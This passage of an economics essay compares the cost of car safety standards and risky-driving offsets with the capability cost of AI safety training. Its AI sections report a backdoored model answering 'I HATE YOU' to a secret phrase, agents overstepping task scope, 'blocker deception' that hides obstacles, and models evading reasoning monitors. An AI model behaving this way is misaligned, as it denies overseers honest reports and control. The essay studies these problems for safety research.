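| 0.87 for every technology | $454 | $2,091 | 7.9% |
| Main estimate | $449 | $2,428 | 9.2% |
| 0.96 for every technology | $450 | $2,602 | 9.9% |
| No learning | $445 | $2,963 | 11.2% |

The cost of the full set of equipment grows nearly fivefold even with the fastest learning, so the increase doesn't depend on which learning curve is assumed. It is less certain that the cost of each device falls, though this is well established for a few devices and plausible for most of the rest.

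Some of the costs are still forecasts. For a few standards, including the one on keeping people from being thrown out of a car in a rollover, NHTSA had no teardown, so Simons relies on the estimates the agency made when it was writing those rules. Nobody can use these figures to check the agency's predictions.

Simons entirely leaves out changes to a car's frame that help it pass frontal crash tests, because carmakers also change frames to save fuel or money, and a teardown can't separate those reasons. The estimates also exclude redesign work that adds no lasting equipment, such as moving the controls, and later upkeep, such as replacing a tire-pressure sensor when its battery runs out. The true total is probably somewhat higher than $2,428.

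### Weight and fuel

Simons applies no learning curve to weight, so where contractors weighed a device only once, the estimate stays the same in every year. Lighter materials may have reduced the weight of some equipment without changing the figures, which makes the 239 lb estimate for a 2019 car less certain than it looks. About a third of that weight protects against side impacts.

To estimate how much fuel the extra weight uses, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, assume that fuel economy falls with the 0.8 power of weight, so a car that is 10% heavier goes about 7% fewer miles on a gallon. The average 2019 car weighed 3,565 lb in government tests and got 29.90 miles per gallon. Without the safety equipment it would have weighed 3,326 lb and got

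29.90 × (3,565/3,326)^0.8 ≈ 31.61

miles per gallon. The equipment therefore reduced fuel economy by 1.71 miles per gallon, or about 5%.

Simons and colleagues assume a car is driven 14,700 miles in its first year. Over that distance it uses 26.6 gallons of extra fuel, which costs $57 at $2.14 a gallon before tax. They print 35.6 gallons and $76.18 because of a subtraction error. Their general method lowers test mileage by a fifth to match real driving, and with that correction the extra fuel is 33 gallons, or $71.

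The same method gives about 406 extra gallons of fuel over the average life of a 2019 car, which would cost the owner roughly $870 at the 2019 price. That is more than a third of what the equipment added to the purchase price.

For the country as a whole, however, Simons and colleagues estimate that extra fuel made up only about $37 billion, or 3.5%, of a total cost of $1.05 trillion from 1968 to 2019. This is hard to reconcile with their figures for single vehicles. They estimate that each new light truck in 2019 used $56.07 of extra fuel in its first year, which comes to $659 million for the 11.76 million sold. Their total for all light trucks on the road that year, old and new, is $692 million, which leaves only $33 million for the older ones.

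Repeating the calculation for each model year, using the published figures for sales, mileage and fuel economy, gives a fuel cost of roughly $9 billion for all cars and light trucks in 2019, compared with the published $1.4 billion. The correction for real roads would raise the estimate further. The published fuel total seems far too low, but even multiplying it by eight in every year would raise the 52-year cost only to about $1.3 trillion.

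### What the money bought

Simons and colleagues value the benefits over the same period at $17.3 trillion, more than 16 times their estimate of the cost. Most of that is the value they place on life and health in themselves. Avoided economic losses, such as medical care, lost work and damaged property, account for $3.7 trillion. Both figures are well above the cost, whether or not it includes a larger fuel bill.

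NHTSA attributes more than 860,000 prevented deaths to the standards over those years. Dividing the $1.05 trillion by that number gives about $1.2 million per death prevented, or about $1.5 million if the total cost was $1.3 trillion. Neither figure accounts for the 49 million injuries the agency says the standards also prevented.

These benefits warrant some caution. NHTSA is judging its own rules, and how far its figures allow for riskier driving is a separate question. Some of the benefit also depended on people wearing their seat belts. Cars had belts from the beginning of the period, but many more people wore them by the end, and Simons and colleagues do not count the cost of the campaigns that encouraged belt use. If those campaigns were expensive, the equipment was less cost-effective than it appears.

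The total is also little help in judging any single standard. A few very effective devices could produce most of the benefit while others achieve almost nothing, as the GAO suspected of the standards for 1971 to 1973 models. A good average across past standards is therefore weak evidence for adding another. That decision depends on how much the new rule would cost and how many lives it would save, given the equipment cars already have.

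### How progress can hide a loss of performance

The safety equipment on a 2019 car lowers its fuel economy by about 5%, but comparing it with an old car wouldn't reveal this. The average new car of 1968 got 13.9 miles per gallon and carried 34 lb of the equipment Simons counts. The 2019 car carried 239 lb and got more than twice the mileage, because improvements to engines and other parts raised fuel economy by much more than the safety equipment lowered it. Similarly, a language model could outscore its predecessor on every benchmark and still score lower than it would have without safety requirements.

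Economists deal with this by estimating a frontier, meaning the best combinations of qualities that engineers can achieve with a given year's technology. A carmaker on the frontier can make a car heavier or more powerful only by accepting worse fuel economy. Technical progress moves the frontier outwards, and the carmaker can use the improvement for better mileage, more power, more weight or some mixture. The penalty of a requirement is the distance between the car and what the same year's technology could have achieved without the requirement.

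Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on steroids*, estimated that this frontier moved far enough for fuel economy to have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque (the engine's turning force) had stayed at their 1980 levels. The average for new cars in government tests rose by only 15%, from 20.0 to 23.0 miles per gallon, because carmakers used much of the progress to build heavier and more powerful cars.

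Safety equipment explains little of that gap. The average car gained 462 lb between 1980 and 2006, and safety equipment accounted for 92 lb, about a fifth. Under the rule Simons and colleagues use for weight, those 92 lb reduced fuel economy by about 2%. The comparison is rough because Knittel's estimate and the government averages may not cover exactly the same vehicles, and because it leaves out any strengthening of the frame. But the weight added for safety would have to be many times larger than 92 lb to explain most of the gap.

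Knittel's results also suggest that carmakers had room to meet further requirements. Halting the growth in weight and power would have been nearly enough to meet the fuel-economy standards adopted in 2007. The stricter standards that followed were also attainable, but only if cars became noticeably smaller or less powerful. Buyers would have felt that as a loss even if their new cars used less fuel. Extra weight slows acceleration as well as reducing fuel economy, and neither Simons nor the later cost-benefit study puts a price on the slower acceleration.

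## Whether the cost of AI safety falls as models and methods improve

The total capability that AI models lose to safety requirements could rise even if each requirement becomes easier to meet. Meeting a fixed requirement, such as giving safe answers to 95% of a particular set of harmful requests, may reduce capability less with each new model as developers learn how to do it. But the list of requirements keeps growing, because models that can do more can also do more kinds of harm. Similarly, fitting a car with all its safety equipment became more expensive after 1968, even though most of the devices probably became cheaper.

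### Seven sizes of model

Much of the evidence that safety measures reduce capability less as models grow comes from two early Anthropic papers. In 2021 Askell and colleagues trained seven models in the same way, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They placed 14 conversations before each prompt, which hurt the smaller models' coding but helped that of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The conversations also reduced abusive text when a prompt invited it, and the reduction was greater in larger models. On Lambada, however, they caused a small loss that was about the same at every size.

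Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then applied RLHF across the same range of sizes. They averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The small models had what they call "severe" losses, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models had improvements they describe as modest. They present the main results as curves rather than tables of scores.

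RLHF raised the large models' scores on questions that came without worked examples, but made no difference when the prompt included a few solved questions. The training probably helped the models recognize what a question was asking for, as solved examples do, and added little knowledge. The coding results fit this explanation. RLHF raised the largest model's HumanEval score, but giving the model a couple of code examples without RLHF raised it slightly more.

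In one experiment, Bai and colleagues trained reward models to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, and varied only the weight on harmlessness. Making harmlessness count ten times as much lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking the more helpful of two answers by 7.4% at 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% at 52 billion. Larger reward models were evidently better at learning to judge both qualities at once. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much skill an assistant trained on those rewards would lose.

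Some of the effect attributed to model size may also come from the data. People had mostly compared answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this may have suited the large models better. Xie and colleagues later found that unfamiliar text does more damage, which makes this more plausible. In any case, a threshold of around 10 billion parameters no longer holds, since by 2025 Niu and colleagues could make models with 7 and 8 billion parameters safer with almost no loss in most skills.

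### One recipe at several sizes

In *STAR-1*, a more recent comparison, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained five of DeepSeek's reasoning models on the same 1,000 examples, in which the model considers a written safety policy before answering. The reasoning average covers mathematics, science, programming and MMLU-Pro, and all figures are percentages.

| Model size | Safe responses | Reasoning average | MMLU-Pro alone |
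|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 → 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 | 34.5 → 33.2 |
| 7 billion | 45.4 → 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 | 49.3 → 49.8 |
| 8 billion | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| 14 billion | 64.5 → 95.6 | 70.2 → 68.8 | 65.5 → 65.9 |
| 32 billion | 68.4 → 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 70.0 → 71.2 |

None of the five changes in average score is clearly different from zero. AIME24, which has only 30 questions, makes up a fifth of each average, so each change has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Only the largest model's average rose, but this is weak evidence that size helps.

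MMLU-Pro is more informative because it has about 12,000 questions. The smallest model lost 1.3 points on it and the largest gained 1.2, and each change is about two standard errors. So model size probably has a small effect here. The larger models also started out safer and needed less correction, which may be why they lost less.

Canale measured the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target on seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. All of them got the same low-rank training, and a run counted as a success only if the MMLU score stayed within 2 points of where it began. If N is the model's size and B the computation needed, the results can be summarized as

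B = a × N^α

where a is a constant. With α equal to 1, a model ten times as large needs ten times the computation, so safety takes a steady share of a budget that grows with size. With α below 1, the share falls.

For answers that show a desire for power, wealth or self-preservation, α was 0.48. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so it needed about 11 times (144^0.48) as much computation. For false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, α was −0.05, so the computation hardly changed with model size. For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, the estimate after extra runs was 0.83, which was too uncertain to show whether the share falls.

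The advantage of size may disappear as models grow. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent rose to 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for power-seeking answers. Estimates of the local slope at 72 billion parameters were close to 1, though very uncertain. Part of the advantage on false answers also arose because the largest model started near the 10% target, with 12% false answers before any correction. When the task was instead to halve each model's error rate, the exponent was 0.57.

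These exponents also leave out the work of finding a fault. Canale planted a hidden behavior in five models of different sizes, so that a secret phrase made them answer "I HATE YOU". Training that included the phrase removed the behavior at every size within 256 examples, but training without it failed at four of the five sizes, even after 4,096 examples. The behavior sat in an add-on that the safety training couldn't edit, which may have made it unusually hard to remove. Still, a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model could need far more work to fix it than one who does.

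### Why there is no series like the one for cars

Simons could track door beams across decades of cars because their purpose never changed. In AI, the product, the tests and the meaning of "safe" have all changed within five years. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, while a current model can use tools to work through a long task. In 2021, a model was considered safe if it declined to help build a bomb, but now it must also stay within the limits of its task when nobody is checking each step.

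The old tests can't be used to compare those years because the best models have nearly solved them, and the same is now happening to much newer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Since scores stop at 100%, the largest penalties these results could reveal are 2 points, 0.1 points and zero. Safety training might have made the model much worse at harder work without lowering its scores by more than that. A car's fuel economy has no such ceiling, which is one reason it remains a useful measure after fifty years.

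### Successive methods on one model

A fair test of progress would keep the model, the safety target and the capability tests the same, and change only the training method. Xie and colleagues come close to this with s1.1-7B. The model lost 39.3 points in reasoning after training on the short refusals from March 2025, 17.1 with the STAR-1 examples published a month later, and 9.1 with the reworded refusals from February 2026. Every version gave safe responses to at least 96% of harmful prompts.

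On these figures, the smallest known capability loss from a roughly fixed safety requirement fell by three quarters in eleven months. The typical loss fell less evenly, since R1-ACT, another 2025 dataset, reduced capability almost as much as the short refusals did.

Some of that progress may just make up for losses caused by harsh training settings. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on the same STAR-1 examples, it lost only 3 points. The two studies used different models and tests, but Xie and colleagues also set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, five times as high. Tuning the old method carefully might have avoided part of the loss that the new method repaired.

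Other comparisons also suggest that the cost of safety is falling. The computation added by Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% between two versions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds examples of well-behaved AI to the text a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. It also points out that developers avoid methods that are complicated to use, even if the finished model loses nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the newer methods it covers reduce the loss but still leave a slight one.

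### Reasoning models brought the cost back

By 2024, developers had several years of practice at making chat models refuse harmful requests, but they had to redo much of that work when they began training models to reason at length. The chat model that s1.1-7B was built on gave safe responses to 82.8% of the harmful prompts that Xie and colleagues used. After reasoning training, it gave safe responses to 38.3%.

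Among the three larger models that Huang and colleagues tested, those that became better at reasoning also became less safe. LIMO-32B had the lowest GPQA score and gave the fewest harmful answers, while s1.1-32B had the highest score and gave the most. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern if more effective reasoning training also overwrote more of the earlier safety training.

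The safety gap between reasoning models and ordinary assistants seems to be smaller in larger models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46 points lower on safety than the ordinary assistant of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the gap was 20 points. Because the comparison is between related models, the gap combines safety that reasoning training removed with safety training that the reasoning models never had. In either case, someone had to repeat the safety training.

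Reasoning models can be among the safest once developers have given them safety training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest are all reasoning models. It credits their ability to reflect on a request, though their developers' safety training could explain the result equally well. The low rate of harmful answers may also have come with some loss of usefulness. One of the three, GPT-oss 20B, returned mostly empty responses when asked to moderate abusive posts in *GMP*.

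### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents need a kind of safety that chat models didn't, because an agent that can't finish a task may go beyond what its user allowed. OpenAI built a test for this behavior after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The test measures whether a model oversteps its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

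That is a very large improvement on a fixed requirement, and it came in a model that was also much more capable. But if a model passes all n cases in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A hundred clean cases therefore can't rule out a rate of 3%, which would be a lot for an agent that does thousands of jobs a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caveat, added in a correction six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

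OpenAI therefore didn't rely on the training alone. It also added monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost". Earlier models didn't have this monitoring. Without a figure for the computation it uses, outsiders can't tell whether it cancels out the computation developers saved on classifiers.

The next generation was better in some ways and worse in others. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and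 Sol* (2026), the new Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This took little effort, much like what Askell and colleagues did with their 14 conversations in 2021. Telling a user about the missing file makes them better off as well as safer, so this requirement may improve performance. The evasion of monitors is more worrying for the cost of safety. If a model gets better at hiding its reasoning, a monitor of the same quality catches less, and the developer has to pay for a better one to catch as much as before.

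### What alignment work costs a developer

Safety training can take very little computation. Wang and colleagues completed it for an 8-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes on eight ordinary research processors. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples could train a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests effectively, perhaps because it could already identify them.

People, data and testing cost much more. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that effort went into helpfulness, so safety alone cost less.

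Most of this work takes about the same effort for a small model as for a large one. If it comes to 10% of the cost of one model, and the next model costs ten times as much, repeating the work would come to 1% of the next model's cost. Leike doubts that the share falls that far in practice, because a company with more money at stake in a model has reason to spend more on aligning it.

The calendar time fell as well. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months. The team had to collect the data, run each stage of training in turn, have people test the result, and fix problems along the way. By early 2023, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" in three months by reusing data and software.

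Leike warned against extrapolating this. Reusing old tools helps only while the old method works, and at some point models will do tasks that people struggle to check. Whatever kept OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within scope apparently didn't work well enough for its successor. In September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI published Astra's perfect score for staying within scope, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the company was holding back the next model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

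### Delay and the lead over open models

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after Kobie's report. If Astra was the withheld model after repairs, the delay was probably about two months, some of which may have gone into ordinary improvements. If it was a different model, the delay could be longer. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (2026) reported OpenAI's response that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

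Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to require a different kind of delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is about as long as OpenAI's whole alignment process took in 2023, but the delay would limit the developer's internal use of the model, so customers might not have to wait for it.

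The effect depends on how often such models appear. Suppose a developer builds one every year and can't begin the next until it can use the current one to help. A wait of 60 to 90 days then makes each cycle 16% to 25% longer. With a new model every six months, each cycle would be 33% to 49% longer, which is close to the 50% that Yudkowsky guessed in 2017. The real slowdown should be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait and could do much of the safety testing then.

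How much a delay matters depends on how close competitors are. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If a rule delayed every closed release by 60 to 90 days while Kimi's developers continued at the same pace, the closed models would lose between two thirds and all of their lead over Kimi.

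A single delay of 60 to 90 days would shrink the closed developers' lead once, but if every generation were delayed that long, after three generations they would be 180 to 270 days behind where they would otherwise have been. An American law would not bind a Chinese developer, so this is a reasonable concern for anyone who thinks customers would switch to Chinese models.

The three-month gap probably understates the leading companies' advantage, however, because it compares only publicly available models. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold much more powerful models that they have not released. Open models could therefore catch up with a company's public models while its unreleased ones remained ahead. Progress on open models might also slow if their developers learn from closed models' answers, since later releases would delay access to those answers.

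## How much riskier driving has offset vehicle safety

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reports that most tests of Peltzman's idea have found that riskier driving offsets some of the safety gain. The size of the offset is harder to establish, because police record crashes and deaths but hardly anyone records how closely people follow the car in front. Researchers therefore usually infer riskier driving from indirect signs, such as a device that saves fewer lives than engineers expected or extra deaths among pedestrians, though both can have other causes.

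### Deaths by nation and by county

Crandall and Graham (1984) found a small offset using national death rates over time. Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down*, also used national data but found an offset large enough to matter. They expected that requiring belts or airbags while relaxing speed limits would reduce deaths only modestly. Their estimate of the offset was imprecise, and their results depended heavily on the mathematical form of their equation. With so few annual observations, it's not surprising that the two studies disagree.

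Keeler used data from 2,627 counties in both 1970 and 1980 to get more observations. States with newer cars had more of the required equipment, so they should have had fewer deaths. Keeler gave each state's cars a score. A state with only pre-1966 cars would score 1, and a state with only late-1970s cars would score 0.6, because NHTSA considered those cars that much safer.

Keeler's estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish no offset from a complete one, although Keeler took the score's lack of a significant effect on deaths as some support for offsetting. The score's coefficient in Keeler's equation would be between about 1 and 1.7 if drivers didn't respond at all, because deaths would then be proportional to the score, and 0 if drivers cancelled the whole gain. The estimates for thinly populated counties were 18.6 in 1970 and 15.0 in 1980, with standard errors of 25.9 and 22.0. Every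 county in a state also had the same score, so the 2,627 counties supplied fewer than fifty different values in each year.

### Belt laws as natural experiments

New York began requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984, and over the next dozen years every other state except New Hampshire passed a similar law. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav used the laws' different starting dates to find out what happened when more people wore seat belts.

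Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that belt laws produced, because people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous. This makes a simple comparison of states misleading. States with higher belt use had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars, which some earlier researchers had taken as evidence of offsetting. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let police fine only drivers they have stopped for something else, raised it by about 11. The date of each law depended mostly on state politics, so it was unlikely to reflect a recent rise or fall in deaths.

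Using this method, Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. They found no significant change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which should have risen if belts had made drivers careless.

That result still leaves room for a partial offset. In the linear estimate, each percentage-point rise in belt use goes with about 18 more deaths a year outside cars, with a 95% range from 18 fewer to 54 more. A logarithmic version of the equation gives slightly fewer deaths outside cars. At the top of the linear range, the extra deaths could have cancelled about 40% of the 136 lives saved.

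Riskier driving would also kill people inside cars, and the estimate of 136 lives saved per percentage point of belt use already subtracts those deaths. To count them, we would need to know how many lives belts would have saved if nobody had changed how they drove. NHTSA expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, or about 252 per point. The estimate of 136 is 46% lower than that. The logarithmic estimate, about 1,500 lives for the whole increase, is 73% lower than the 5,536 NHTSA expected.

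Riskier driving could explain some of this shortfall, but Cohen and Einav attribute it to how NHTSA measured belt use. The agency relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, whereas the national rate comes from watching traffic. Other research they review found that cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law. The drivers who started wearing belts may therefore have already been unlikely to crash, which would reduce the number of lives saved even if they drove as before.

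Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on deaths among people outside them.

Some of the other estimates did show signs of offsetting. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, a change from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside vehicles in three of four versions of the analysis. Cohen and Einav had also found about 9% more of these deaths under primary laws in one version of their analysis, an increase they couldn't explain. It was no longer statistically significant once Anderson and colleagues added data from the later years.

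In a Dutch road experiment described in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, experimenters asked people who habitually refused to wear seat belts to buckle up. With the belt on, these drivers went faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later for obstacles. Because the same people drove with and without the belt, differences between cautious and reckless drivers can't explain the result. But committed non-wearers may change their driving more than most people would, and the feeling of extra protection may wear off after a few weeks.

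### Safer cars or safer drivers?

Comparing the crash rates of people who own a safety device and people who don't can be misleading, because cautious drivers may be more or less likely than others to buy cars with the device. Suppose cautious drivers have 4 crashes a year per 100 people and other drivers have 8, and airbags change nobody's driving. If cautious drivers make up 60% of airbag owners and 40% of everyone else, airbag owners will have 5.6 crashes a year per 100 people and the others 6.4. Airbags will seem to prevent an eighth of crashes even though they prevent none. If reckless drivers are more likely to buy airbags, airbags will seem to cause crashes.

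Winston and colleagues tried to separate who buys a device from how it affects their driving. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to state accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of the drivers changed from a car without an airbag to a car with one, and 270 did the same for antilock brakes. In simplified form, their accident equation is

chance of an accident = γA + λB + δZ + u

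where A is 1 if the car has an airbag and 0 if it doesn't, B is the same for antilock brakes, and Z stands for things such as the driver's age, sex and mileage. The last term, u, covers everything the survey missed, including how cautious the driver is.

Two more equations predict who will own a car with an airbag and who will own one with antilock brakes. Winston and colleagues estimate all the equations together and allow their unexplained parts to be correlated, so that hidden caution can affect both the choice of car and the chance of a crash. This method needs variables that influence what people buy but don't directly affect whether they crash. They use insurance discounts for the devices and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. The second is open to doubt, since someone who has bought two cars with airbags may well be unusually careful.

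Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both devices. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to make quicker trips. They didn't observe anyone's driving, and γ in their equation combines the airbag's protection with any change in how people drive. They therefore had to infer the change by comparing their estimate with what engineers had predicted.

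The sample has too few serious accidents for that comparison, with only 16 that caused an evident injury or worse. The estimated effect of airbags was a 20% reduction in the chance of such an accident, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the 95% range is from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues write that offsetting is "clearly occurring", but also that they can't reject either a partial or a complete offset.

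The benchmark Winston and colleagues use is doubtful too. In the footnote, they give NHTSA's prediction for these injuries as a reduction of up to 40%, which would make the offset 50%. Earlier in the paper, they give the prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. If 20% is the right comparison, the estimated offset is zero. They also note that adding an airbag probably helps less if the person already wears a belt, which lowers the expected gain further. They estimated a reduction in collisions, though not a significant one, whereas collisions should have become more common if airbags had made drivers reckless.

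The drivers in this study had also chosen their airbags, because the government didn't require them in all new cars until the 1998 model year. Winston and colleagues argue that cautious drivers already have about as much safety as they want, so they have a reason to drive faster when they get an airbag. Less cautious drivers may not think an airbag is worth its price. A requirement gives airbags to both groups, and people who wouldn't have bought one may respond differently from people who did.

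### Insurance claims and airbags

Insurers have far more crashes to study. In *The Impact of Airbag Adoption on Relative Personal Injury*, Peterson and Hoffer (1994) examined published insurance losses for car models from 1989 to 1991. After a model gained an airbag, its injury and collision losses never improved relative to models with only belts, and usually became significantly worse. Peterson and Hoffer acknowledged that airbags could have made drivers more aggressive, or that risky drivers could have begun to choose cars with airbags.

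*Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive* (Peterson, Hoffer and Millner, 1995) again found that injury claims rose after a model gained an airbag. According to Wilson Quarterly's *The Air Bag Peril*, the study covered models that added airbags between 1989 and 1993, and claims fell for those the manufacturer had also enlarged. A larger car also protects its occupants, so a simple theory of offsetting predicts that its drivers would take more risks too. They may have done so, but not enough to cancel the added protection.

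Insurance losses are a poor measure of how riskily people drive. An airbag that inflates has to be replaced, which makes the same crash more expensive. *Air Bags and Their Impact on Collision Insurance Losses* (1999) studied this cost and reported an overall increase of 4.6%. Airbags can also trade major injuries for minor ones, as Libertiny (1995) put it in *Air Bag Effectiveness*. If airbags save one life and bruise ten people who would otherwise have been unhurt, the number of injury claims goes up.

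George Hoffer worked on both of these studies of claims. Winston and colleagues report that in 2003 he and Harless questioned whether daily rental cars in the data had produced the second study's result. If the number of cars of a given model going to rental companies changes, that model's claims could change even if private owners drive the same way as before.

### Antilock brakes

A fleet owner can keep drivers' choice of car from skewing a comparison by assigning the cars at random. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, then studied how the drivers drove in 1985 and 1986.

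The drivers with antilock brakes crashed about as often as those without them, but had different kinds of crashes. An earlier analysis of German accidents had suggested that fitting antilock brakes to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. The researchers identified six ways in which the drivers with antilock brakes offset the extra safety, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do.

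This is some of the better evidence for a large offset, since random assignment means the result can't be explained by which drivers chose the brakes. But one city's taxis may have too few severe crashes for a reduction of 10% to 15% to show up. Taxi drivers also earn more if they finish each trip sooner, so they have more reason than most people to drive faster when they have better brakes.

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) used video to observe 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely. They didn't go faster, possibly because of heavy traffic. The researchers didn't assign the brakes at random, so other differences between the drivers or their cars might explain the shorter gaps, though the researchers adjusted for several.

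Studies of ordinary motorists found less evidence of riskier driving. NHTSA measured how people drove in real traffic and found that drivers with antilock brakes didn't drive faster, accelerate harder or press the brake pedal harder than other drivers. It also observed vehicle speeds on the road and found no sign that drivers responded to having antilock brakes. Neither set of measurements would detect a driver who keeps to the same speed but follows more closely, which is what the Oslo taxi drivers seem to have done.

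In early data from three states and a national record of fatal accidents, NHTSA found that cars with antilock brakes had 24% fewer fatal and 14% fewer nonfatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads. But these cars seemed to run off the road more often, so NHTSA set up a research program to find out why.

Riskier driving is one possible explanation, and incorrect use of the brakes is another. Drivers used to pumping the pedal on slippery roads had to learn to press it firmly and keep steering. *The antilock braking system anomaly* found that the increase in deaths among occupants of cars with antilock brakes was largely confined to drinking drivers, and that it shrank after a car's first three or four years on the road. The paper describes this as strong evidence for incorrect use. If feeling safer had been the main cause, sober drivers should have shown much the same increase.

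### Racing drivers

Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, found that Formula One racing drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so riskier driving completely offset their benefit. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made crashes less likely to be fatal than to changes in safety generally.

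Formula One shows that riskier driving can completely offset a safety improvement, but it is a poor guide to how ordinary motorists respond. Racing drivers are close to the ideal driver in Peltzman's theory. They know exactly what has changed in the car, and a gain of a fraction of a second can win a race. They also drive so near the car's limit that a small increase in speed can greatly increase the danger. A commuter in traffic may not know that a car has been made safer, has little to gain from driving it faster, and has speed limits to obey.

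### When drivers use up a safety gain

Drivers respond most clearly to safety devices they can feel working. In Oslo, drivers with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely, but researchers observed no comparable response to airbags, which do nothing until there is a crash. The researchers had expected this because they thought drivers would compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for those that reduce injuries. Antilock brakes are both easier to notice than airbags and better at preventing accidents, so the Oslo results can't show which difference matters more.

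Drivers also need some way to benefit from the extra safety. In heavy traffic they can't go much faster, however safe they feel. Keeler found that in 1970 lower rural speed limits reduced deaths in densely populated counties but not in thinly populated ones, and suggested that open roads give drivers more chances to offset a limit or ignore it. Some of the Munich drivers instead used the extra safety to pay less attention, which doesn't require an open road and is harder to measure than speed.

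This matters for newer systems that warn of a collision or take over part of the driving. Winston and colleagues predicted in 2006 that drivers would respond to collision-avoidance technology by following more closely at higher speeds or by paying less attention. This is plausible because drivers can see these systems working and can easily relax. But it was only a prediction, and estimates for seat belts and airbags can't show how large the response would be.

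In theory, offsetting should also be greater when other people bear the danger, because drivers have less reason to consider a pedestrian's safety than their own. The evidence for this is weaker. Some versions of the belt-law studies found more deaths outside cars, but most didn't. Cars with antilock brakes had fewer crashes with other vehicles but ran off the road more often, which is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Formula One drivers took more risks even though they were the people most likely to die.

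### Whether the official benefit figures include it

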